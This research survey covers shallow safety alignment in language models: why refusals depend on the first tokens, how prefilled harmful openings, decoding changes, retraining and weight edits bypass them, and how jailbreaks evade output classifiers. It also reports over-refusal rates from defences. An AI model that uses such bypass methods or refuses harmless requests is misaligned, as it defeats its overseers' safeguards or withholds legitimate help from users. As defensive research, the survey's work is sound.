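A chat model that begins an answer with "I cannot" nearly always goes on to refuse, and one that begins by agreeing often goes on to help. Safety alignment seems to work largely by making the model more likely to open with a refusal. This would explain why changes to decoding can be so effective at bypassing refusal, since they either make a compliant opening more likely or supply one.

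### Comparing a model with its base model

Researchers study this with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. At position $t$ of an answer, the divergence between an aligned model and its base model is

$$D_t = \sum_{v} P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid c, x_{<t}) \,\log \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid c, x_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid c, x_{<t})}$$

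Here $c$ is the request, $x_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if both models give every token the same probability.

Suppose the first token can only begin a refusal or begin to comply. If the base model refuses with probability 20% and the aligned model with probability 95%, the divergence is

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.20} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.80} \approx 1.34$$

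If the two models give a later token probabilities of 60% and 62%, with one alternative, the divergence there is less than 0.001.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the aligned and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. They then ran these answers through both versions of each model and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. A few words into a harmful answer, the aligned model therefore predicted the next token much as the base model did. They called this pattern shallow safety alignment.

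The researchers also tested how much a refusing opening reduces harmful answers from models without safety training. The aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers gave base models openings like these, let them write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were harmful. With no opening, the base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests and the base Gemma model to 85.4%. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, about the same as the aligned models' rates of 0% and 2.1% with no opening. The wording of the opening matters, since both base models still gave harmful answers about 14% of the time after "I apologize" alone.

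Refusal probably depends on the first words because text that starts to refuse usually continues that way, and base models learn this pattern from ordinary writing. The experiment shows that safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing only the opening, and the divergence curve is evidence that it does.

### Two probabilities

If we ignore harmful answers that begin with a refusal, the risk of a harmful answer is the product of two probabilities:

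$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{complying opening}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{complying opening})$$

Suppose a model starts with a complying opening 0.1% of the time, and harm follows that opening 90% of the time. The overall risk is 0.09%. More training of the same kind might make the opening ten times rarer and reduce the risk to 0.009%, but anyone who can force the model to use that opening would still get a harmful answer 90% of the time. If training instead left the opening at 0.1% and reduced the chance of harm after it to 5%, the overall risk would be 0.005%, and forcing the opening would raise it only to 5%.

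An ordinary refusal test can't distinguish between these two kinds of training, because both give a harmful-response rate near zero. The difference appears when a tester writes the beginning of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. Qi and colleagues' aligned Llama model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

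Newer models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that a 25-token harmful opening reduced refusal from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, OpenAI's model with downloadable weights. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token opening. The researchers looked for refusal phrases in the 50 tokens after the opening, so they would have missed indirect refusals and later ones. The weakness matters most for models with downloadable weights, since most users of newer Claude models can't supply an opening.

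The models rarely changed course partway through a harmful answer, but this doesn't seem to come from an inability to detect harm. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity at that point, and it distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy, so the information was present in the models.

Retraining experiments also suggest that refusal depends on the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained the aligned Llama model on harmful examples, its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they added a penalty for changing the model's probabilities, concentrated on the first five tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%. A company that retrains models for customers could use such a penalty, but someone who has the model's weights could leave it out.

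### Why training changes mainly the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data contain no examples of recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it writes itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what comes after one.

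Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical explanation based on autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue whatever text has already begun. They assume that after enough tokens of either a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model gives its next token a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small.

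Their first proposition is that when a model gives one token nearly all the probability at a position, small changes to its weights barely affect the probabilities there. With two possible tokens, one token's probability $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)$ as the gap between their scores changes. This rate is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%.

The second proposition applies this to training. In both supervised training and DPO, the update is a sum of contributions from each position in the answer. Positions where the base model is already nearly certain contribute little, so the early tokens dominate. After "I cannot", the base model would have continued the refusal anyway, so training on the later tokens changes it little. The base model is also nearly certain of the later tokens in the rejected harmful answer of a DPO pair, so training does little to reduce their probability.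 Lyu and colleagues prove that this pattern persists over many updates, provided the updates are small enough in total.

The researchers' assumption is much stronger than their measurements support. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 50% on average. Their limit on how much the probabilities can respond is proportional to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ equals 1, and every position satisfies the resulting limit, early or late. The researchers describe the measurements as support for a weaker version of the assumption. But the average may combine many nearly certain tokens with a few uncertain ones, and the argument would then still hold for the nearly certain tokens.

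*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training signal weakens over the course of an answer. Early tokens influence everything after them, so the weights that affect them receive corrections from many parts of the answer. Later tokens depend on a longer context and have less influence, so the corrections are weaker. On this account, safety training starts to change the whole answer but doesn't finish.

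Bach and colleagues count "base-favored tokens", those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, as a sign of unfinished learning. They found 45 in harmful contexts against 30 in harmless ones at early positions, and 35 against 25 later. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because base-favored tokens are by definition less probable after alignment, and some must exist wherever the two models differ. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some differences may come from the change of version.

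Both explanations predict strong learning at the start of an answer and weak learning later. They differ on whether later positions are hard to train in general, or only when the training examples contain nothing new there. An experiment by Lyu and colleagues helps to separate these possibilities. After extra training on ordinary refusals, Llama 2 still produced harmful content 75–84% of the time when its answer began with a harmful opening. When they used the same requests but placed each refusal after the start of a harmful answer, the rate fell to 4–21%. The model can therefore learn quickly at later positions if the examples are suitable. This supports Lyu and colleagues' explanation, and Qi and colleagues' simpler one, although the training signal may also weaken later in the answer.

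In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) attributes this dependence to what training rewards. Young proves that the training signal at each token position equals the covariance between the answer's expected harm and the direction in which training could change that token's probability. Once an answer is certain to count as harmful, later tokens can't change the expected harm, so the covariance is zero and the model learns nothing at those positions. This holds even when the model is very uncertain about its next word.

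### Training a model to turn back

Based on their explanation, Qi and colleagues trained a chat model to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. They made 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately, and otherwise to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep the rest of its behaviour the same. They started from the finished Llama 2 7B chat model because Meta's training process is not public.

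| Test | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG attack, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied decoding settings, first request set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, second request set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The last three rows are the most informative, because the training examples contained neither GCG text nor unusual decoding settings. The improvement there suggests that shallow alignment was partly responsible for those failures too. General usefulness fell only slightly: the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

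However, this protection weakens as the harmful opening gets longer. Zhang and colleagues tested models trained this way with much longer openings, and refusal fell to about 40% after 500 tokens. For Gemma 2 9B, it was between 47% and 61% on four request sets. That is much higher than the original model's rate of about 1% or less, but still unreliable. Training on openings of up to 100 tokens seems to have moved the weak point further into the answer. It did not make Gemma refuse more harmless XSTest requests; the rate was 14.0% before training and 12.8% after. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that works during decoding.

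Besides depth, another limit is that recovery learned at one place in an answer carries over only partly to another. Lyu and colleagues tested models on answers that began as refusals and turned harmful later. Llama 2 with Qi-style training continued the harmful part 18% to 34% of the time, depending on its length. They then trained the model to recover from harmful text at many positions, each time choosing the position where it was most likely to continue. This reduced the rate to between 3% and 6% and changed the results for harmful openings little. On Gemma 2 9B, the same training also helped with later harmful text but made the model worse at recovering from harmful openings, with rates of 14% to 29% compared with 7% to 23% for Qi-style training.

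### Making the decision explicit

Two methods from late 2026 train models to consider safety before they answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Training began with 100 worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning with four rewards: for assessing safety in the reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two consistent, and offering useful alternatives. GPT-4o graded the responses.

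Sun and colleagues also trained on maths, coding and general knowledge. When a safety update would have made reasoning worse, they removed the conflicting part. On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average score on general tests fell only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%, but over-refusal worsened more.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Safe responses, average of two test sets | Harmless requests refused, average of three test sets |
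|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| SAVeR² without harmless lookalikes | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| SAVeR² with harmless lookalikes | 96.0% | 22.3% |

"Harmless lookalikes" are benign requests that resemble harmful ones. Adding them to the training more than halved over-refusal but lowered safety by about three points. Sun and colleagues' main safety results for this model match the version trained without lookalikes, which refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Neither version had both those safety results and the lower over-refusal rate.

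Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that the start of an answer controls the rest and try to use this. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. In one version, which needs no judge, reinforcement learning rewards a decision that matches the conversation's known label, as long as a reply follows. The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns.

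| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five attack sets | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies to attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
| Average on general tests | 66.3% | 66.8% | 65.0% | 64.6% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
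| Harmless XSB requests refused | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

XSB is another over-refusal test. Both models kept their general abilities but refused at least 1.8 times as many harmless requests. Attacks written by people still often succeeded against Llama.

The explicit decision matters more than the assessment before it. In a version trained with an outside judge, removing the decision line reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tried. When they overwrote the decision, the safety of the reply shifted in the direction of the new decision, even though training had also made the reply itself more resistant. The model therefore still depends on a short early passage. ShallowDefend makes the decision in that passage better informed, which should help most when users can't write the passage for the model.

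### Does a flatter curve mean a safer model?

Researchers often present a divergence curve that stays high throughout the answer as evidence of deeper safety. Qi and colleagues' training raised the later part of the curve and made the model more robust. They call the higher curve "a positive indicator" that alignment reaches deeper into the answer. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a similar pattern over long reasoning, but says only that it is "consistent with" less reliance on superficial cues. In both cases, the same training changed the curve and the behaviour, so the results can't show that one caused the other.

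A low divergence curve throughout a harmful answer means that the aligned model has almost the same probabilities as its base model, so it will continue the answer in almost the same way. To recover, the model must therefore diverge from its base model somewhere in the answer, but the divergence doesn't have to be spread evenly.

Return to the model whose chance of harm after a complying opening falls from 90% to 5%. Its total divergence from the base model over the rest of the answer, averaged over its own continuations, must be at least

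$$0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.90} + 0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.10} \approx 2.0$$

This follows because the KL divergence between the harm labels can't exceed the divergence between the answers they describe. The model could meet this minimum with a divergence of 0.02 at each of 100 tokens, or with a divergence of 2.0 at the one token where it returns to refusing. The chance of harm would be the same in both cases, even though the curves would look very different.

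High divergence can also have nothing to do with safety. If developers trained a model to answer everything in French, it would differ from an English-speaking base model at nearly every position without being any safer. Style also accounts for much of the divergence in measured curves. *EOPSA* (2026) sorted the tokens on which a model in training differed most from its teacher into categories, and the safety-related categories accounted for only 48.3% of the divergence. When *SafeSteer* (2026) used answers from an unsteered Llama model to find the tokens that matter for safety, it selected mostly formatting, such as line breaks.

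The divergence curve also depends on the text used to measure it. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers, where a model that can switch to refusing at any point should differ from its base model at many positions. On the model's own refusals, the later divergence could be near zero because the base model would also continue a refusal once it had begun. The curve also depends on the comparison model. Ma and colleagues' trained model differed from the original chat model throughout the response, largely because it used a new format. Its divergence from an untrained model given the same instructions peaked near the decision and then faded.

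Some models have become safer through training that mostly changed the start of their answers. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained each model to match a copy of itself that had been given a safety instruction. On harmful requests, the copy differed from the original mostly in the first 10 tokens, and the difference shrank after about 30. Although the training concentrated on those early tokens, it improved the balance between safety and reasoning, and the trained models held up against jailbreaks that adapted to them.

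Results for STAR-1, an earlier safety-trained reasoning model, are also hard to reconcile. *DeShortcut-Align* classes it as shallow because its divergence is low or falls steadily. But in Sun and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter STAR-1 model responded safely to 98% to 99% of StrongREJECT requests, whether they were asked directly or with either of two kinds of jailbreak. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and resisting a jailbreak prompt is easier than recovering from a harmful opening. To find out whether a model can recover, a tester has to insert harmful text at several depths in its answers and count how often the model continues that text.

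## Does safety training remove harmful capabilities or suppress them?

The evidence so far suggests that safety training mainly suppresses harmful capabilities. Models that refuse a harmful request usually keep the ability to answer it, and people who get past the refusal can recover much or all of it. However, safety training does more than teach a model to refuse, because it reorganises the weights that produce harmful answers.

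### What each answer predicts

If safety training has only suppressed a capability, the model should show it at full strength once someone gets past the refusal, and restoring it should take little training. A model that has lost the capability should instead give wrong answers when the refusal is bypassed, and should need about as much training to regain it as a model that never had it would need to learn it.

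The cost can be written as a ratio:

$$\frac{C_{\text{safe}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

$C_{\text{safe}}$ is the amount of training the safety-trained model needs to reach a given accuracy, and $C_{\text{new}}$ is the amount needed by a similar model that never learned the subject. A ratio $C_{\text{safe}}/C_{\text{new}}$ near 0 means suppression, and a ratio near 1 means removal. Suppose a model gets 80% on a chemistry test before safety training and declines every question afterwards. If 100 training examples bring it back to 79%, and a similar model that never learned chemistry needs 100,000 examples to reach 79%, the ratio is 0.001. If the safety-trained model needs 90,000 examples, the ratio is 0.9 and little of the capability was left. Values in between are possible, since training could damage a capability without destroying it.

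The retraining examples must not contain the answers to the test questions, or the model may be learning those answers instead of recovering a capability it already had. If a little retraining restores a capability, it was still there, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester chose a poor method.

A refusal rate can't replace these measurements. A model that learned chemistry and then learned to refuse questions about it could refuse 100% of dangerous chemistry requests, and so could a model that learned the same refusals but no chemistry. A third model that knows no chemistry and never learned to refuse would attempt every request and get it wrong. Its 0% refusal rate would make it look the most dangerous of the three, although it could give no more help than the second.

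Refusals and capability can also rise together. GPT-6 Astra refuses far more of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak requests than GPT-5.6 Sol does. OpenAI's system card for Astra also reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges set by the security company Irregular, while Sol solved 34. OpenAI rates Astra's cybersecurity capability as Critical, the top level of its risk framework, while the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol one level lower, at High.

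### Toxicity in GPT-2

Researchers can study the calculations inside a model as well as its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field, called mechanistic interpretability. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used this approach to find out what happened to toxic language in GPT-2 Medium after they trained the model with DPO.

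GPT-2 Medium represents each token as a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers, which its 24 layers update in turn. Each layer includes 4,096 neurons. Leaving out the rest of the layer, the update to a vector $x$ is

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The vector $k_i$ determines what neuron $i$ responds to, and $v_i$ is what it adds when it responds. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to zero or just below. Adding $v_i$ makes some tokens more probable and others less probable.

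To find the neurons behind toxic text, the researchers trained a simple classifier that recognised toxic comments from the model's internal vectors with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose $v_i$ pointed in the direction the classifier associated with toxicity. Many of these neurons promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one neuron's $v_i$ during generation reduced the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen because they draw extremely toxic text, which confirmed that the vector contributed to the toxicity.

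The DPO training paired ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences with toxic ones and trained the model to prefer the ordinary ones. After about 6,000 pairs, the average toxicity score was 0.208. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

The toxic neurons had barely changed. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But the vector $x$ that reached the toxic neurons had changed. Suppose that $x \cdot k_i$ used to be 2 for one of them, so the neuron added about 1.95 times its toxic vector. If earlier layers shift $x$ so that the product is −1, the neuron adds −0.16 times that vector and no longer boosts the swear word.

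This shift came from tiny changes spread over many neurons in the earlier layers. Most neurons are inactive at any moment, which in GPT-2 means that $\sigma$ gives a small negative number. If a thousand of them have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each $v_i$ by 0.01 in one direction, together they move $x$ by 1 in the opposite direction. No single neuron changes much, so the model keeps its other abilities, but the total shift is enough to avoid activating the toxic neurons.

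Lee and colleagues then edited a small number of weights without retraining, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its original 0.453. The closeness of the match means little, because a larger or smaller edit would presumably have given a different score. But the edit contained no toxic text for the model to learn from, so the ability to produce such text must have stayed in the weights. This is clear evidence of suppression, and stronger evidence than the small size of the weight changes from safety training, since small changes can have large effects.

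The result may not fully extend to modern chat models. Swearing is a habit of word choice, and a model could store the knowledge needed to make a weapon quite differently. GPT-2 Medium is also tiny by current standards. On the other hand, Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were small and scattered because DPO penalises a model for moving too far from its original probabilities. Developers commonly use a similar penalty in other kinds of preference training, which may therefore also produce small, scattered changes.

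### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that larger chat models need in order to write harmful answers. They started with harmful answers to 412 AdvBench requests, which they got from versions of each model that no longer refused. For each weight $W$, they calculated the score

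$$W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on a harmful answer, which is high when the answer is improbable. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus this score. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that makes the harmful answer more probable. The researchers excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions and set the rest of the highest-ranked ones to zero, a procedure called pruning.

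The researchers pruned only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers fell sharply, even when the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer or disabled refusal. Most scores on general tests changed little, and the largest drop was in following instructions. Pruning random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

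The same weights contributed to several kinds of harmful output. For example, when the researchers chose weights using only requests for malware, pruning them also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Overlapping examples can't explain this, because the researchers had removed requests that belonged to both the pruning and testing categories. The method can't isolate every ability, though. Pruning the weights behind answers to trivia questions reduced harmful answers roughly in step with trivia scores.

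Orgad and colleagues compared models at different stages of training to see where this separation came from. They measured how far pruning could reduce the StrongREJECT harmfulness score without lowering scores on trivia questions by more than 10 percentage points. For the results in the table, they gave every model a harmful opening and also disabled refusal in the models trained beyond the base stage.

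| Model and stage of training | Harmfulness score before pruning | Reduction from pruning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 0.70 | 47.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised examples | 0.60 | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after DPO | 0.64 | 94.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.66 | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.79 | 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.55 | 18.3% |
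| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.66 | 39.7% |

In the OLMo model, harmful answers became easy to separate from other abilities only at the DPO stage. The Mistral chat model was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, and its harmful answers stayed hard to separate. Both results suggest that safety training causes the separation, but they don't prove it, because DPO also trained OLMo on other things and the companies' training differed in many ways. Orgad and colleagues call for a controlled experiment.

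The reductions remained when refusal was disabled, which shows that safety training reorganised the model well beyond its refusals. If training had only taught an otherwise unchanged model to refuse, pruning should have worked about as well on the base models as on the safety-trained ones.

The scores before pruning, however, are consistent with suppression. With refusal bypassed, OLMo's harmfulness score was 0.60 before DPO and 0.64 after it, and the Llama chat model scored higher than its base model. Training had concentrated the ability to write harmful answers in fewer weights without weakening it. The StrongREJECT score doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so some loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

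Even pruning seems not to remove harmful capabilities completely. When the researchers retrained the pruned models on a few dozen harmful examples, harmful answers partly returned. Much of the knowledge must have survived pruning, because so few examples could hardly have taught a model about five kinds of harm. However, a judge model rated the pruned models' answers less useful to a malicious user than those of retrained models that had never been pruned, which had a median score of 9 out of 10. Some of the pruned models' answers had the form of a harmful answer but contained nothing usable.

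Pruned models could also still explain why a request was harmful, at least when the researchers supplied the start of an explanation to prevent a refusal. Recognising harm and producing it therefore depend partly on different weights. But the separation was incomplete, as the pruned Llama model wrongly called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%, and refused 70.1% of ordinary questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%.

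The size of the effect is also less certain than the table suggests, because the table's figures come from AdvBench requests like those used to choose which weights to prune. On a separate set of requests, with the same two obstacles to harmful answers removed, pruning reduced the Llama chat model's score only from 0.67 to 0.35. The researchers describe pruning as a way to study models, not as a defence ready for use.

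### Accuracy after a bypassed refusal

If a capability is only suppressed, the answers a model gives when its refusal is bypassed should be as good as its other answers. This is hard to check with real weapons questions because few people can tell whether the instructions would work, and outsiders rarely have a version of the model without safety training to compare against.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions and 1,000 school maths problems. They gave some models a standing instruction to decline the subject and trained others to decline it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to seem to involve crime or weapons, which triggered the model's existing safety training. They then applied eight published jailbreaks and marked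 the answers.

Their measure, the jailbreak tax, is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{bypassed}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{original}}$ is the accuracy before the model learned to refuse, and $A_{\text{bypassed}}$ is the accuracy of the answers it gave after a successful jailbreak. Refusals don't count as wrong answers, so the tax measures answer quality separately from how often the jailbreak works.

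The relative losses in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. One jailbreak cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on maths problems by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. The largest loss for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%. Jailbreaks that got past refusals equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so an attack success rate is a poor measure of how useful the answers are.

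The maximum possible tax is lower on multiple-choice questions. The same Llama model answered 79.2% of the biology questions correctly, and guessing among four options would give 25%. A complete loss of this ability would therefore produce a tax of about 68% rather than 100%.

If training had removed a capability, the model's answers would be poor under every jailbreak. A large drop in answer quality under one jailbreak is therefore not evidence of removal, and the best estimate of what remains comes from the jailbreak with the smallest drop. Some jailbreaks caused almost no drop, so the model's maths and biology abilities were intact, and the other jailbreaks had interfered with its use of them.

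However, that conclusion follows partly from the experiment's design. An instruction to decline maths questions can't remove a model's maths ability, and brief refusal training was unlikely to. The study shows that a model can refuse nearly everything on a subject without losing any of its ability, but it doesn't show that commercial safety training leaves dangerous knowledge equally intact.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five newer models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced outside testers who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks. The researchers asked the questions in ten different ways and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might.

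When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7% on average and only 2% under the strongest jailbreak. With that much reasoning, Opus 4.6 still did better on every benchmark under the average jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning of the five benchmarks, and 12.0% on the one that relies most on recall. In a preliminary test of a longer, agentic task, the average loss was 40%. Five benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways, but the losses may be larger for the complicated work a real project would involve.

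The two studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found no lower jailbreak tax in larger Llama models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, while Zhu and colleagues found that the loss shrank as Claude models improved. The headline figures aren't directly comparable, because 92% is the worst result from the Nikolić study, while 33.1% and 7.7% are averages from the Zhu study. But the most likely explanation for the different trends is what the jailbreaks did to the request.

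Many of the jailbreaks in the Claude study disguised the question, so the model had to decode it before answering. Stronger models were better at this. In transcripts the researchers read from three models, success at recovering the question correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79). In the Llama study, the jailbreaks that lowered accuracy most changed the request substantially. Extra capability may help little if those changes make the problem unclear or lead the model toward a different kind of answer. The Llama models also differed less on the maths problems, where the smallest originally scored 82.1% and the largest 95.1%.

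Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. The evidence supports that advice, especially for the strongest attackers. It is less informative about whether safety training suppresses dangerous knowledge, because the biology questions were harmless and the models would have answered them without a jailbreak. The study measured how much capability a model loses when jailbroken, and the researchers assumed that the loss would be similar for dangerous questions. If safety training had damaged some dangerous knowledge, this test would not have detected it.

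A more direct test would give the same dangerous questions to the released model, with its refusals bypassed, and to a version that never had safety training. If the released model still did worse under the best jailbreak, that would suggest it had lost capability. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to versions without safety training.

### Refusals in tests of dangerous capabilities

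Developers test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. If the model refuses a test question, its score doesn't accurately measure what it can do.

OpenAI identifies refusals in these tests and counts them as successes. The result is meant to be a conservative upper bound, as if the model would have answered every refused question correctly. Let $r$ be the share of questions the model refuses and $a$ its accuracy on the others. The upper bound is

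$$(1 - r)\,a + r$$

Counting refusals as failures gives the lower bound, $(1-r)\,a$. For a model that gets 60% of its attempted questions right, the results would be:

| How the tester counts refusals | Model refuses 10% | Model refuses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 54% | 30% |
| Left out | 60% | 60% |
| As successes | 64% | 80% |

When a capability test counts refusals as successes, more safety training can make a model look more dangerous. OpenAI warns of this in its results for Astra, which refused more often than earlier models on some biology and chemistry tests. Some of its scores jumped as a result, and OpenAI attributes the jumps mostly to safety training rather than greater capability.

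Counting every refusal as a success gives an upper bound on a model's score. If that bound is below a danger threshold, the tester can rule out that level of capability on that test. If it is above the threshold, the model may be dangerous or may have refused a lot. The bound can also be too low. OpenAI trains its models to give safe partial answers as well as refusals, and the test would probably mark such an answer wrong if the software didn't recognise it as a refusal.

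Testers can instead try to prevent refusals. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests so that the outside testers could probe the model more deeply. The model can still refuse without the filters, so testers need to count those refusals. In another assessment, SecureBio reported that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 52.0% on 322 questions about practical virology, above the score of every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio observed no refusals, so the score would be the same under all three ways of counting.

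A developer can also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't learned to refuse. Zhu and colleagues used such a version of Opus 4.6 for their test of agents. With this method, the developer doesn't have to guess what the refused answers would have been, though the helpful-only version may differ from the released model in other ways.

All three methods are based on the assumption that a model may still be able to do what it refuses to do. OpenAI appears to assume the same about Astra. At launch, the public version refused advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code to prove that a vulnerability can be exploited. OpenAI planned to loosen the safeguards within weeks, through a programme called Daybreak, so that defenders could use the model for some of this work. This would be of little use if training had removed the ability.

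### When suppression can be enough

Removing a capability isn't always necessary. Users of a hosted model can't edit its weights, and the company that runs it can add safeguard classifiers, watch for repeated attempts at misuse, suspend accounts and fix newly discovered weaknesses. It can also give trusted customers access to a useful capability, which would be impossible if training had removed it.

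Two layers can stop much more than one. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the classifier misses it:

$$P(\text{harm reaches user}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{classifier misses} \mid \text{model complies})$$

If a jailbreak makes the model comply 50% of the time and an output classifier misses 1% of the resulting answers, the user gets a harmful answer in 0.5% of tries. The classifier doesn't depend on the model's refusals, so it can still work when shallow alignment has failed.

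But the second probability depends on the attack. Zhu and colleagues tested their jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests against the classifier that protected Anthropic's strongest models at the time. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past it. The strongest evaded it in 92% to 100% of cases, while reducing the three protected models' accuracy by less than 5%. With a miss rate of 95%, the user in the example would get a harmful answer in 47.5% of tries.

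Suppression can therefore be enough for a hosted model if the other safeguards hold, or if the company notices an attack before it does much damage. The strongest jailbreak needed a long automated search against the classifier, which a company has some chance of detecting. Most users will never attempt this, and for the few who might, the company's safety claim depends more on its classifiers and monitoring than on the model's refusal rate.

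The argument is much weaker for released weights. A person who downloads a model can leave out the classifiers, and the developer can't see how the copy is used or withdraw it. Only one person has to get past the refusals, because they can share the altered model with people who lack the skill to do it themselves. The GPT-2 experiment needed only a small edit, and brief retraining has undone the refusals of larger models. Theft of a hosted model's weights would create the same situation.

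Refusals in a released model still prevent casual misuse and accidental harm, and they may be enough for a weak model with no dangerous knowledge. If a model has serious capabilities, its developer has to assume that someone will use them without the refusals. The weights are then safe to release only if that use would be acceptable, or if the developer has kept the capabilities out of the model by filtering its training data or truly removed them by unlearning.

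## Can harmful capabilities be removed from a model?

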